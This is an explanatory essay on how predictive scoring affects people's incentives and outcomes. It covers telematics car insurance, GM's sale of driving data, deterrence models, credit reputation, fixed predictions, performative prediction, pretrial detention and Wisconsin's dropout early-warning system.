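
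Peppet doubts that withholding information protects people much from insurers, which are good at drawing conclusions from silence and usually know what information their customers have. Peppet also argues that banning a question rarely helps. If employers can't ask women whether they plan to have children, applicants who don't plan to can still say so, and employers may draw conclusions about those who say nothing.

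*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) finds that letting consumers share their data can benefit them by making firms compete harder for their business, though the gains depend on consumers coordinating what they reveal. The paper studies firms that set prices by what each person is willing to pay. Sharing is less favourable to high-risk customers in insurance, because a driver who reveals a high risk is more expensive to cover.

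### A driving monitor in practice

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the first major monitoring programme in US car insurance, using data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The insurer offered new customers a device that plugged into the car and recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and hard braking for up to six months. Drivers who agreed got an average of 4.6% off their first premium, then a further discount or a surcharge at renewal, depending on how they had driven. Drivers knew which behaviour counted, but not the exact formula.

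Only about 10% to 20% of the insurer's customers completed its driver monitoring. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, almost all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. In the six months after monitoring, drivers who finished made 22% fewer claims than those who didn't. Among those who finished, the best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more.

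People also drove more safely while the device was in the car. Jin and Vasserman compared each driver's claims during and after monitoring, and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. Monitoring reduced claims by 23%, or about 0.9 per hundred drivers in six months. The average driver who completed monitoring had the device for 142 days, so they estimate that a full six months would have reduced claims by about 30%. Safer driving under observation explains 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first six months. The rest exists because safer people volunteered.

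The drivers had fewer accidents while they were monitored, so they weren't merely gaming the score, but this extra safety disappeared once monitoring ended. The effect might be smaller for people who didn't volunteer, since those who expect to be able to drive more carefully have more reason to sign up.

The insurer did not raise prices for customers without monitors as safe drivers accepted monitoring, although the unravelling argument implies that it would. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need to gain $93 to accept monitoring, about 12% of the annual premium, but the average renewal discount was 7%. Riskier drivers disliked monitoring more, which made volunteering a slightly better sign of safety. Competition also protected drivers who refused, because they could switch insurers if theirs charged them more.

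Jin and Vasserman used these estimates to simulate what would happen if the insurer set its most profitable prices, and if it also had to share the monitoring data with its rivals.

| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Data shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average discount for accepting a monitor | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of all drivers in the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
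| Consumers' gain over actual prices, per driver per year | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

Even at its most profitable prices, the insurer would charge drivers who refused monitoring only 2.7% more. It would do better to pay people to accept monitors than to penalise those who didn't. If it had to share the data, rivals could lure away drivers shown to be safe, so it would have less reason to pay for monitoring. Consumers would then be worse off than if the insurer kept the data and set its most profitable prices, but still better off than at the prices it actually charged.

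The protection for people who refuse may weaken as monitoring spreads. In the three states used for these simulations, no other insurer offered monitoring until the second half of 2016, so drivers who refused could easily find an insurer without it. By 2017, insurers with more than 60% of the US market offered it. Even so, *Despite Potential Savings, Many Drivers Are Too Worried About Data Privacy*, an October 2025 article on a commission-funded insurance comparison site, reports that 88% of US drivers are not enrolled. If that is roughly right, insurers can't conclude much from a refusal.

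### Is watching fairer than predicting?

A monitor lets a careful eighteen-year-old show an insurer that they drive more safely than most people their age. The insurer can then base the price more on how the person drives and less on age, address or a credit-based insurance score. Monitoring also gives people a reason to drive better, which a surcharge for being young can't do. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the monitoring programme was worth $13.30 per driver per year, after counting the insurer's gains and its rivals' losses, and that 64% of this came from safer driving.

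*Privacy Protection, At What Cost?*, a 2023 article summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings*, argues that the social benefits of tracking drivers far outweigh the drawbacks, including the loss of privacy, and that restrictions on tracking such as California's lead to more deaths.

But monitored drivers are still judged partly by prediction. The insurer in the study calculated a starting price the same way for monitored and unmonitored drivers, using factors such as age, location and credit history, and then adjusted it for the monitoring score. A careful driver with poor credit still paid more than an equally careful driver with good credit. To make monitoring a fairer alternative, insurers would have to drop the other factors or give them much less weight.

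People don't always choose the behaviour that a monitor records. A nurse who drives home after a late shift may score worse than an office worker, and a driver in a crowded city may have to brake hard because of other people's mistakes. Insurers have a reason to count night driving, since it may well predict accidents, but the nurse would pay more because of working hours rather than carelessness.

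Monitoring drivers is probably fairer than pricing by age or credit history if they can refuse without a large penalty and the insurer collects only what it needs. But it is much more intrusive. An insurer that charges by age needs a date of birth, while detailed trip data can show when someone leaves home and, if it includes location, where they worship or whom they visit.

### Driving data sold without clear consent

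General Motors (GM) collected driving data from millions of drivers through its Smart Driver programme, which ran from 2016 to 2024. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026), GM presented the programme as a way to drive more safely and promised not to share data with insurers without permission. It then sold the data to brokers, which sold it to insurers. Some drivers paid higher premiums as a result.

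Many customers joined GM's driver-monitoring programme while buying a car at a dealership. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports the states' allegations that dealership staff earned bonuses for enrolling people, and that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers it wasn't monitoring them. GM later removed these customers from the programme without telling them about the mistake, but allegedly didn't withdraw the data it had already sold. Insurers could see the start and end times of each drive, how often the driver braked or accelerated quickly, and whether they broke the speed limit.

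The Federal Trade Commission announced its case against GM in January 2025 and finalised the order a year later. The order bans GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For twenty years, GM must get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing data from their cars, with a few exceptions such as emergencies. For the same period, it must let drivers request copies of their data and ask for it to be deleted.

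In May 2026, GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million, which the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) calls the largest penalty yet under the state's privacy law. It was the first case in which California enforced the rule that companies must limit the personal data they collect and use. LAist reports that GM made about $20 million from the data sales between 2020 and 2024.

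The largest settlement came on October 29, 2026, when GM agreed to pay $220 million to 36 states. Nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*, so the settlement comes to about $21 per driver. GM says it ended Smart Driver in 2024 and has strengthened its privacy practices. A separate lawsuit by Texas continues.

Selling data this way removes much of what makes monitoring defensible. The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study chose to take part, got a discount and knew their insurer was watching, so they had a financial reason to drive more carefully. GM's customers had no such reason if they didn't know insurers would see the data. The new consent rules give customers back the choice but don't limit what an insurer can charge someone who refuses.

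## Does judging dispositions weaken the incentive to act well?

Drivers in the monitoring study drove more safely while their next premium depended on how they drove. The *incentive to act well* is the value of a benefit multiplied by how much acting well raises the chance of getting it. If careful drivers have an 80% chance of a $100 discount and careless drivers have a 30% chance, the incentive to drive carefully is $50. If the insurer instead gave the discount to everyone over thirty, the incentive would be zero, even if people over thirty were safer drivers.

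An accurate prediction can therefore give people little incentive to behave well. The strength of this incentive depends mostly on whether their conduct can change the prediction.

### When punishment deters

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, work this out for people deciding whether to commit a crime. Someone who offends gains ρ but risks a punishment that would cost them κ. Someone who doesn't offend gets ω, such as the wage from a legal job, though a court may still punish them by mistake. A person offends if

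ρ − κ × Pr(punished | offends) ≥ ω − κ × Pr(punished | does not)

where the two probabilities are the chance of punishment for someone who has offended and for someone who hasn't. Rearranging gives

Pr(punished | offends) − Pr(punished | does not) ≤ (ρ − ω) / κ

The right-hand side is the extra gain from offending divided by the cost of punishment. If a crime pays $6,500 more than honest work and punishment would cost the person $10,000, the right-hand side is 0.65. This person will offend unless offending raises the chance of punishment by more than 65 percentage points.

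The court influences the left-hand side. It can't see how tempted anyone is, but it knows which group each person belongs to. It also sees evidence, s, which tends to be higher for guilty people. One group may have worse lawful jobs than another and so offend more often. The evidence depends only on whether the person offended.

To minimise crime, the court should make guilty people's probability of punishment exceed innocent people's by as much as possible in every group. Suppose it is deciding whether to punish people with evidence s. Punishing them raises the probability for the guilty in proportion to how common s is among the guilty, and the probability for the innocent in proportion to how common s is among the innocent. The difference grows only if s is more common among the guilty, so the court should punish in exactly those cases.

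This rule doesn't depend on the person's group or its crime rate. Everyone faces the same cut-off, so innocent people in every group run the same risk of wrongful punishment, and guilty people in every group have the same chance of escaping punishment. Equal error rates are a common standard of fairness between groups. The result holds even if some people would never offend and others always would, because the court's rule affects only the people in between.

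### More accuracy, less deterrence

A court that wanted to be right as often as possible would consider group membership. If one group offends more often, the same evidence is more likely to indicate guilt when the accused belongs to that group, so the court would require less evidence to convict its members. But people can't change their group by obeying the law. Adjusting the evidence threshold for group membership moves it away from the point at which offending makes the most difference to the chance of punishment.

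For example, suppose evidence scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for innocent people and 2 for guilty people. A score of 1 is equally likely in both groups, so it is the best cut-off for deterrence. The court then punishes 84% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent, a difference of 68 percentage points.

Alternatively, the court could punish anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty, given both the evidence and the group's base rate, p. This probability is called the posterior. Evidence of s multiplies the odds of guilt by e^(2s − 2), so the posterior reaches 50% at

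s = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

| Rule | Group's base rate | Cut-off | Guilty punished | Innocent punished | Difference | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for all | Any | 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 | 84% |
| 50% posterior | 27% | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 0.625 | 87% |
| 50% posterior | 73% | 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 0.625 | 87% |
| 50% posterior | 12% | 2 | 50% | 2% | 0.48 | 92% |
| 50% posterior | 88% | 0 | 98% | 50% | 0.48 | 92% |
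| Group alone | 12% | None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 88% |
| Group alone | 88% | None | 100% | 100% | 0 | 88% |

Using the base rates makes the court more accurate but weakens the incentive to obey the law. The person with a temptation of 0.65 would stay honest under the common cut-off but offend under any of the other rules. The incentive falls in the low-crime groups because guilty people often escape punishment, and in the high-crime groups because innocent people are often punished. Half of the innocent people in the 88% group are punished, so they gain much less by staying innocent.

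A court that judged people by their group alone would remove any incentive to act well. If the groups' base rates were 12% and 88%, it would still be right more often than a court that applied the same cut-off to everybody.

The example keeps the base rates fixed for illustration, but in the model they would rise as the incentive fell. A rise in the 12% group would bring its cut-off back towards 1 and restore some of the incentive, while a rise in the 88% group would push its cut-off further from 1.

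The result also depends on the decision being yes or no, and prices can work differently. In the earlier car insurance example, a clean driving record multiplied the premium by 0.9, which saved a driver with a neutral credit history $96. A driver with poor credit paid 1.5 times as much, so a clean record saved them $144. The credit surcharge may be unfair, but it increases the reward for driving without accidents. A fixed surcharge of $400 would leave the saving at $96.

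### The cost of maximum deterrence

The main objection to the common cut-off is that it punishes people who are probably innocent. When the evidence is 1, it favours neither guilt nor innocence, so the probability of guilt is the group's base rate. The court would punish someone from the 12% group who is 88% likely to be innocent, while sparing people from the 88% group who are 85% likely to be guilty. In the 12% group, 58% of the people it punished would be innocent. Jung and colleagues' court accepts this because its only aim is to reduce crime.

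Nurhan and Short (2026), in *Modelling crime response to deterrence*, start from a similar model but require the same posterior threshold for everyone, because different standards of certainty for different groups may be unethical or unlawful. Their judge also uses the crime rate for the whole society instead of each group's own rate, which they regard as a form of prejudice. The police may investigate groups at different rates, and the evidence may separate guilty from innocent people better in one group than in another.

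Under these conditions, equal false positive rates generally don't minimise crime and may be impossible to achieve. Nurhan and Short reach the same result for broader aims that also count the harm of punishing innocent people, although the fair policy is sometimes still the best.

Crime can also never fall to zero in their model. If nobody offended, a judge who relied on the crime rate would consider every suspect innocent, however strong the evidence. People would then have no punishment to fear, so some would offend.

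The two models disagree less than they seem to. Jung and colleagues themselves find that equal error rates can stop being optimal when the quality of the evidence differs between groups. If a test is perfect for one group and unreliable for another, equalising the errors would mean deliberately misjudging people in the first group. Their result still holds when only policing differs, provided that the error rates cover only people the police have inspected. But differences in policing do affect the incentive. If the police inspect half of a group, regardless of guilt, the difference of 0.68 falls to 0.34.

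Both models support the claim that evidence about a person's conduct gives them a reason to behave well, while information they can't affect doesn't. The case for equal error rates is less robust. Neither paper measures how real people respond to changes in a court's rule, and many people who commit crimes probably have only a vague idea of the odds.

### Low expectations and the decision to train

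In Jung and colleagues' model, the court commits to a rule in advance. But employers usually judge each worker after seeing a test or an interview, and their expectations of a group affect how they interpret the result. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows how these expectations can hold back one of two groups that start out identical.

In their example, workers want a better job that only trained people can do well. Each worker decides whether to train and then takes a test. Trained workers pass or get an unclear result, while untrained workers fail or get an unclear result.

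Suppose the result is unclear for 60% of trained workers and 30% of untrained ones. The better job is worth an extra $8,000 to a worker, and training costs vary from worker to worker, spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. The employer gains as much by promoting a trained worker as it loses by promoting an untrained one, so it promotes people with unclear results only if at least half of them are trained.

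| | Employer promotes unclear results | Employer rejects unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of promotion if trained | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion if untrained | 30% | 0% |
| Value of training to the worker | $5,600 | $3,200 |
| Workers who train | 56% | 32% |
| Trained share of unclear results | 72% | 48% |

Both policies are self-confirming. If employers trust a group, 56% of its members train, which justifies the trust. Only 32% train if employers distrust the group, so employers are right to reject its unclear results. Employers could trust one group and distrust the other indefinitely without making a statistical mistake. But they would be wrong to conclude that the distrusted group is naturally less able, because the two groups' training rates would swap if employers' expectations did.

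A single employer can't solve the problem by being more generous. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one generous employer barely affects that decision, and it loses money on the people it promotes. Employers as a whole would gain from trusting both groups, because they would have more trained workers to choose from.

The simplest remedy would be to require employers to treat workers with the same test results the same way. Coate and Loury set it aside because a regulator would need to see everything an employer sees. This may be easier when a model makes the decision, since a regulator could inspect its inputs and formula. However, inputs other than group membership can still reveal someone's group.

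Coate and Loury study a rule that requires employers to promote both groups at the same rate. This can end the stereotype by giving more people a reason to train. But employers may meet the requirement by promoting some workers who fail the test, and workers have no reason to train if they will be promoted regardless.

In our example, if the distrusted group makes up less than about 30% of the workforce, employers end up promoting about 21% of its members who fail the test, and 44% of its members train, up from 32% but still below the other group's 56%. With a very accurate test or a more valuable job, the requirement can leave the group with fewer trained workers than before.

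Laboratory evidence is more encouraging. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot easily reproduced the good outcome, in which the stereotype disappears, though participants invested more than the theory predicted. Real workers face larger costs and know less about what employers will do, so the experiments can't rule out the bad outcome in labour markets.

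### Scores that work as reputations

Predicting a person's disposition from their own acts can strengthen the incentive to act well. If a car lender treats a missed credit card payment as a sign of future risk and raises its interest rate, a cardholder who knows this has another reason to pay on time. The late fee might be $26, while a worse credit record could add hundreds of dollars to the cost of a car loan.

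The economist Bengt Holmström described a similar effect in his model of career concerns, which explains why managers may work hard without a bonus. A manager's results depend on ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the results and base future pay on the ability they infer from them, so managers work hard to look able. Employers expect this and aren't fooled. But a manager who stopped making the effort would look less able than they were. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some of the mathematics without changing the main results.)

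This incentive depends on employers being unsure of a manager's ability. Suppose their uncertainty about a new manager's ability is as large as the typical effect of luck on one year's output. They will give the first year's results half the weight in their estimate, so $1,000 of extra output raises their estimate of the manager's ability by $500 a year. If ability never changes, employers are much more certain of it by the tenth year. They give that year's results a weight of only one-eleventh, so the same extra output raises their estimate by about $91 a year.

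Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Scores and Inequality across the Life Cycle*, apply this idea to borrowing. In their model, some people are more patient than others, and lenders can't observe patience directly. Lenders infer it from how people save, borrow and repay, and a credit score partly reflects that inference. Leaving aside random influences on the decision, a borrower repays if

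value of reputation after repaying − value of reputation after defaulting ≥ [U(income) − U(income − debt)] / β

Here U is the satisfaction a person gets from spending a given amount, and β measures how much they care about the future. The right-hand side is the sacrifice of repaying, which is larger for impatient people, whose β is lower, and for people on low incomes, who have to give up more important spending to repay the same debt.

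In one numerical example, 7.5% of borrowers default when lenders track past behaviour, compared with 52% when they don't. Chatterjee and colleagues chose the numbers to show how their model works, so these aren't estimates for any real credit market. The difference is large because borrowers in the model repay only to protect their reputation. Real borrowers may also fear a lawsuit or feel obliged to repay.

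If lenders could observe patience directly, borrowers in this illustration would default as often as they would without any tracking. Repaying wouldn't improve a lender's opinion of them, because the lender would already know how patient they were. Reputation therefore gives people a reason to act well only while their disposition is partly hidden, and a much more accurate predictor could weaken that reason.

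With a threshold, the incentive also depends on how close someone's score is to it. On our earlier scorecard, where a first missed payment lowers the score by 52 points and the threshold is 542, a borrower with 640 points could miss one and still get a loan, but a borrower with 580 couldn't. Someone with only 500 points would be refused either way, so this lender gives them no immediate reason to keep paying on time, though a few years of prompt payments might eventually raise their score enough to qualify.

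A stronger incentive to repay doesn't necessarily make borrowers better off. The working paper *A Quantitative Theory of the Credit Score* (2020) concluded that banning the tracking of credit behaviour would do more harm than good, because people would have less reason to repay and lenders would charge more. In the published version, Chatterjee's *A quantitative theory of the credit score* (2023), a ban still weakens the incentive to repay, but poor young adults of the less creditworthy type gain from it.

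Chatterjee and colleagues report that the average person starting adult life in that model is also better off without tracking, even though loans cost more. People born impatient can then borrow on the same terms as everyone else, and this protection against being born impatient outweighs the loss from more defaults. Since this conclusion reversed between drafts, neither version is a firm basis for deciding whether to ban credit scores.

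Reputation gives people an incentive to change only what they can control. Chatterjee and colleagues also examine an attempt by US regulators to keep unpaid medical bills out of credit reports. Their model predicts that more patients would have left bills unpaid, which is a real drawback of the policy. But a patient with no savings may be unable to pay after an operation, whatever happens to their credit score.

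### Predictions that no action can change

A score can use many facts about a person's conduct and still leave that person no way to change the decision. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) call such a prediction fixed and describe a test for it.

In their simplest example, a lender knows only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Either answer can change from no to yes but never back. Most past applicants repaid, except among the 42 who were 60 or older and had applied before, 27 of whom defaulted. The most accurate rule therefore refuses everyone in this group. They can't become younger or undo an earlier application, so none of them can do anything to get a loan, including the 15 who would have repaid.

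With more features, it is harder to tell who is stuck with a refusal. The test first lists every combination of features a person could reach, given what can change and how. For example, someone can gain a degree but not lose one, and can't add two years to their account history without becoming two years older. The test then runs the model on every combination. If the model refuses all of them, the person can't reverse the refusal by changing their features.

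Kothari and colleagues tested three common types of model on three public consumer credit datasets. The table gives the share of refused applicants who could do nothing that would get them accepted.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost (successive decision trees) | Random forest (averaged decision trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
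| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

No type of model was best on all three. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, with an AUC of roughly 0.78, but the random forest gave fixed refusals to a much larger share of the people it turned down. A lender that chose XGBoost could therefore have left fewer people with a refusal they couldn't change, with almost no loss of accuracy. It could also drop features that lead to fixed refusals, or replace them with ones that people can change.

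Simpler checks can miss most of the people who have no way to be accepted. Kothari and colleagues also used an existing method that considered only basic limits, such as features that can only increase. About 99% of the people refused by the FICO regression model then appeared to have a way to be accepted, but the full test found that 22.2% had none.

Lenders that tell rejected applicants how to improve may give them advice they can't follow. DiCE, a tool that generates advice for rejected applicants, recommended impossible changes to 42.1% of the people rejected by an XGBoost model on the FICO data. An applicant who tries to make such changes may waste years.

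The figures come from models that the researchers trained themselves, so they don't show how often real lenders make fixed refusals. They probably understate how many people those models leave stuck in practice, because the test rules out only changes that are impossible for everyone. For example, it would count doubling one's income as an option for someone caring full-time for a sick parent.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a useful incentive, because the change that gets someone accepted might be gaming rather than improvement. Fixed predictions can therefore be desirable in content moderation, where a platform doesn't want spammers to escape detection by altering a few words. A lender needs its decisions to respond to improvement but not to gaming, and the test can help with this only if somebody first works out which changes are improvements.

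Kothari and colleagues' method checks people one at a time, so an audit based on past applicants could miss a kind of person who has never applied. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) introduces a method that checks a whole range of possible applicants without needing a dataset. It either finds groups of feature combinations for which the prediction is fixed or certifies that everyone in the range could change their prediction. A lender could run this check before using a model on anyone.

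## Do predictions cause the outcomes they predict?

A prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a lender expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, and the borrower defaults, though they might have repaid a loan at a lower rate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of such cases. A *performative prediction* is one that changes the outcomes or the data it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, in which saying "I promise" is a performative utterance because it makes a promise instead of describing one.

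### Three routes from a prediction to the data

Treating someone according to a prediction may change the outcome, as the high interest rate does. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example in which a model predicts that a patient will die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

People may also respond to their scores. Some borrowers game them, and some workers don't train because employers expect little of them. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider such responses harder to deal with than the effect of interest rates. A lender can predict default separately for each rate it might charge, but customers who change their habits weaken the correlations the model learned.

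Finally, the decision may change whose outcomes the lender observes, because the lender learns about repayment only from the loans it approves. According to Fybish and Susnjak, a group can shrink with each round of retraining until it disappears from the data. This can happen without anyone becoming more or less likely to repay.

### A lender that retrains its model

Suppose a lender can't tell its applicants apart, so it predicts the same default risk for all of them and charges them all the same rate. At the lowest rate, 10% would default. A higher prediction means a higher rate, and each extra percentage point of predicted default adds half a point to actual default:

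actual default = 0.10 + 0.5 × predicted default

The lender starts by predicting that nobody will default, and 10% do. It retrains its model on these results, predicts that 10% will default and raises its interest rate. Now 15% default, so it retrains again.

| Round | Predicted default | Actual default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 0.130 |
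| 3 | 15% | 17.5% | 0.145 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 18.75% | 0.153 |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |

Each round halves the gap between the prediction and 20%. The prediction settles there because predicting a 20% default rate produces one (0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20). The model is then calibrated, so an auditor who compared its predictions with the results would find no error. But the predictions caused half of the defaults, since only 10% of borrowers would have defaulted at the lowest interest rate.

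### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces. Retraining a stable model gives the same model back. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when each possible model is tested on the data that it would itself produce. If D(θ) stands for the data that model θ produces, then

- θ is stable if it has the lowest error of any model on D(θ)
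- θ is optimal if its error on D(θ) is lower than, or equal to, the error of any other model θ′ on D(θ′)

The last column of the table gives the average of (outcome − prediction)², counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The stable prediction is 20%, but the optimal one is 0%. Predicting 0% understates the risk but has the lowest error, because it keeps rates low and outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone repays. Each round of retraining makes the model fit the previous results better but increases its error on the next ones.

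The optimal model isn't necessarily good for the people it scores. Suppose two groups of students would graduate at rates of 60% and 40% without predictions, and each prediction shifts a group's actual rate by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%, in the same direction. By a formula from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable model predicts about 63% and 37%, and these predictions come true. The optimal model predicts 70% and 30%, and the actual rates become 65% and 35%. Exaggerating the difference pushes the groups' graduation rates further apart, which makes each student's result easier to predict but harms the group with the lower rate.

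In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use "learning" for fitting a model to present conditions and "steering" for moving people towards conditions that suit the model. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces give no reason to change it.

Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

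ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The error measure determines γ, the least it curves as the model changes, and β, a limit on how fast its slope can change. For the squared error of a single prediction, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the loan example, ε is 0.5. If each point of predicted default instead added 1.2 points to actual default, the lender's predictions would go from 0% to 10%, 22% and 36%, and keep rising until every borrower defaulted.

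The condition also requires the error measure to be smooth and to curve everywhere. If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. But when predictions have only a small effect on the data, stable and optimal models are close together, so a lender loses little accuracy by simply retraining.

### Finding the effect in the records

Our lender can't tell from its latest records that its interest rate affects defaults. It predicted that 20% of borrowers would default, and 20% did, but the records would look the same if 20% defaulted at any interest rate. If the lender believed that the rate made no difference, it would see no reason to expect fewer defaults from cheaper loans.

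Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when records can reveal the effect of predictions on outcomes. If a model's predictions follow exactly and smoothly from the facts in a borrower's file, the records generally can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of those facts. Under certain conditions, they can if the predictions contain some randomness or come in steps. For example, a lender with price bands could compare borrowers just above and just below a boundary, whose files are nearly the same but whose rates differ. The lender must also have recorded its predictions, which many organisations don't do.

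The loan story is a standard example in this literature, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use it only as an illustration and don't estimate the effect from credit data. The 0.5 in our example is also only an assumption. Fuster and Willen (2017) provide better evidence that expensive loans cause defaults. They studied US mortgages whose interest rates had fallen sharply when they adjusted to the market, and estimated that halving a borrower's payment cut the risk of falling behind by about 55%. Market rates, rather than credit scores, caused those changes, so the study supports the link from payments to default but doesn't measure how many defaults credit scoring causes.

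### Predictions that defeat themselves

Acting on a prediction can also make it false. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that predict which patients will soon have to return, then give those patients extra care so that they don't.

Whether a self-fulfilling or self-defeating prediction is harmful depends on what it predicts.

| | Self-fulfilling | Self-defeating |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | A lender charges a high rate, and the borrower defaults because of it. | A hospital gives a patient extra care, and the patient stays well. |
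| Low risk | A lender charges a low rate, which makes the loan easy to repay. | A hospital sends a patient home, and the patient gets worse. |

Zezulka and Genin point out in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that self-fulfilling predictions of high risk are especially hard to notice. If patients a hospital considered safe get worse, the doctors learn that something is wrong. But when a borrower predicted to be high-risk defaults, the lender may conclude that nothing could have prevented it.

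Drawing on a recent case in Austria, Zezulka and Genin consider, as one of their main examples, an employment service that uses risk scores to decide who gets job training. Administrative records from Switzerland show that workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places on the most effective courses, although they stood to benefit most from them. A model trained on those records would give such workers high risk scores partly because they had missed out on training. If officials then reserved the courses for people with better prospects, the predictions would keep coming true. Zezulka and Genin report that giving priority to the workers at highest risk would narrow the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work again, without increasing long-term unemployment overall.

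They recommend predicting what would happen under each available treatment. Our lender would then report a 10% default risk at the lowest rate and 20% at its current rate. A bank concerned with profit and a regulator concerned with hardship could both use these figures, even if they disagreed about which rate to charge. But such predictions need evidence about causes, which ordinary records often can't provide.

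### What pretrial detention does to people

Bail scores predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again before trial. Jail largely prevents both, so a high-risk prediction that leads to detention is unlikely to come true before the trial, even if it would have come true had the defendant been released. But detention may affect what happens to the defendant afterwards.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, estimated these effects using court and tax records. They compared defendants assigned to strict and lenient bail judges, since courts assigned cases more or less at random. Comparing detained and released defendants directly would be misleading, because judges detain people who already look riskier.

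Suppose that a hypothetical strict judge detains 50% of defendants and a lenient one detains 30%. If 53% of the strict judge's defendants are later convicted and 50% of the lenient judge's are, then detaining 20 more defendants in every 100 led to 3 more convictions. Detention therefore raises the chance of conviction by 3/20, or 15 percentage points, for the defendants whom only the strict judge would detain. The method provides little evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

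Dobbie and colleagues found that detention significantly increased convictions, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. They argue that being in jail weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations. Detention also made people less likely to have a formal job later or to receive benefits linked to work and taxes, probably in part because a conviction makes employers less willing to hire them.

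In Dobbie and colleagues' 2016 working paper, pretrial detention had no net effect on future crime. Detention reduced crime before trial, but it may have led to more crime later, cancelling out the reduction. The study therefore doesn't show that detention makes people commit more crime overall, nor does it support the idea that detention reduces crime in the long run.

The extra convictions could still affect later predictions, because convictions add points to a defendant's PSA scores. Suppose a judge detains someone because of a high score, and that person pleads guilty to a charge they would otherwise not have been convicted of. If the police arrest them again, that conviction will raise their score, even if they are no more likely to miss court or offend. Dobbie and colleagues measured the effect of detention rather than of risk scores, so how often this happens is unknown.

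### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used a model called the Dropout Early Warning System to predict whether each public middle-school student would finish high school on time. The model used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, absences, family income and the size of the school. Schools could look up the results, and counsellors used them to decide which new students to help first. The state meant its high-risk predictions to be self-defeating, because it wanted those students to graduate.

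*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using data on more than 200,000 students. The system ranked them well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk. But this doesn't show that the system helped anyone. If schools had given the high-risk students enough help to raise their graduation rate to 97%, the system's labels would have looked uninformative.

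To estimate the label's effect, the researchers compared students just above and below the cutoff between risk categories. These students were almost equally likely to graduate, but the schools saw different labels for them. The higher-risk label may have increased the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be zero. The result was no clearer for schools that regularly used the system. Two earlier randomised trials of similar systems, with 73 and 41 schools, also found little effect beyond a small drop in chronic absence.

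A warning can't help a student unless the school does something useful with it. The state offered training but didn't tell schools exactly how to act on the scores, and it didn't systematically record what they did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The weak result could therefore mean that students got little extra help, or that the help didn't work.

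Perdomo and colleagues also found that the state could have targeted help about as well using only facts about schools and districts, without individual scores. Wisconsin's schools are so segregated that, within a single school, students' test scores and other individual facts were only weakly related to whether they graduated. Much of a student's apparent risk therefore reflected which school they attended. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting at the level of schools or districts would also be "much more actionable". The researchers assume that help works about equally well for everyone who isn't already very likely to graduate, and they warn against applying their argument to very different places, such as New York City.

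### Can a prediction always come true?

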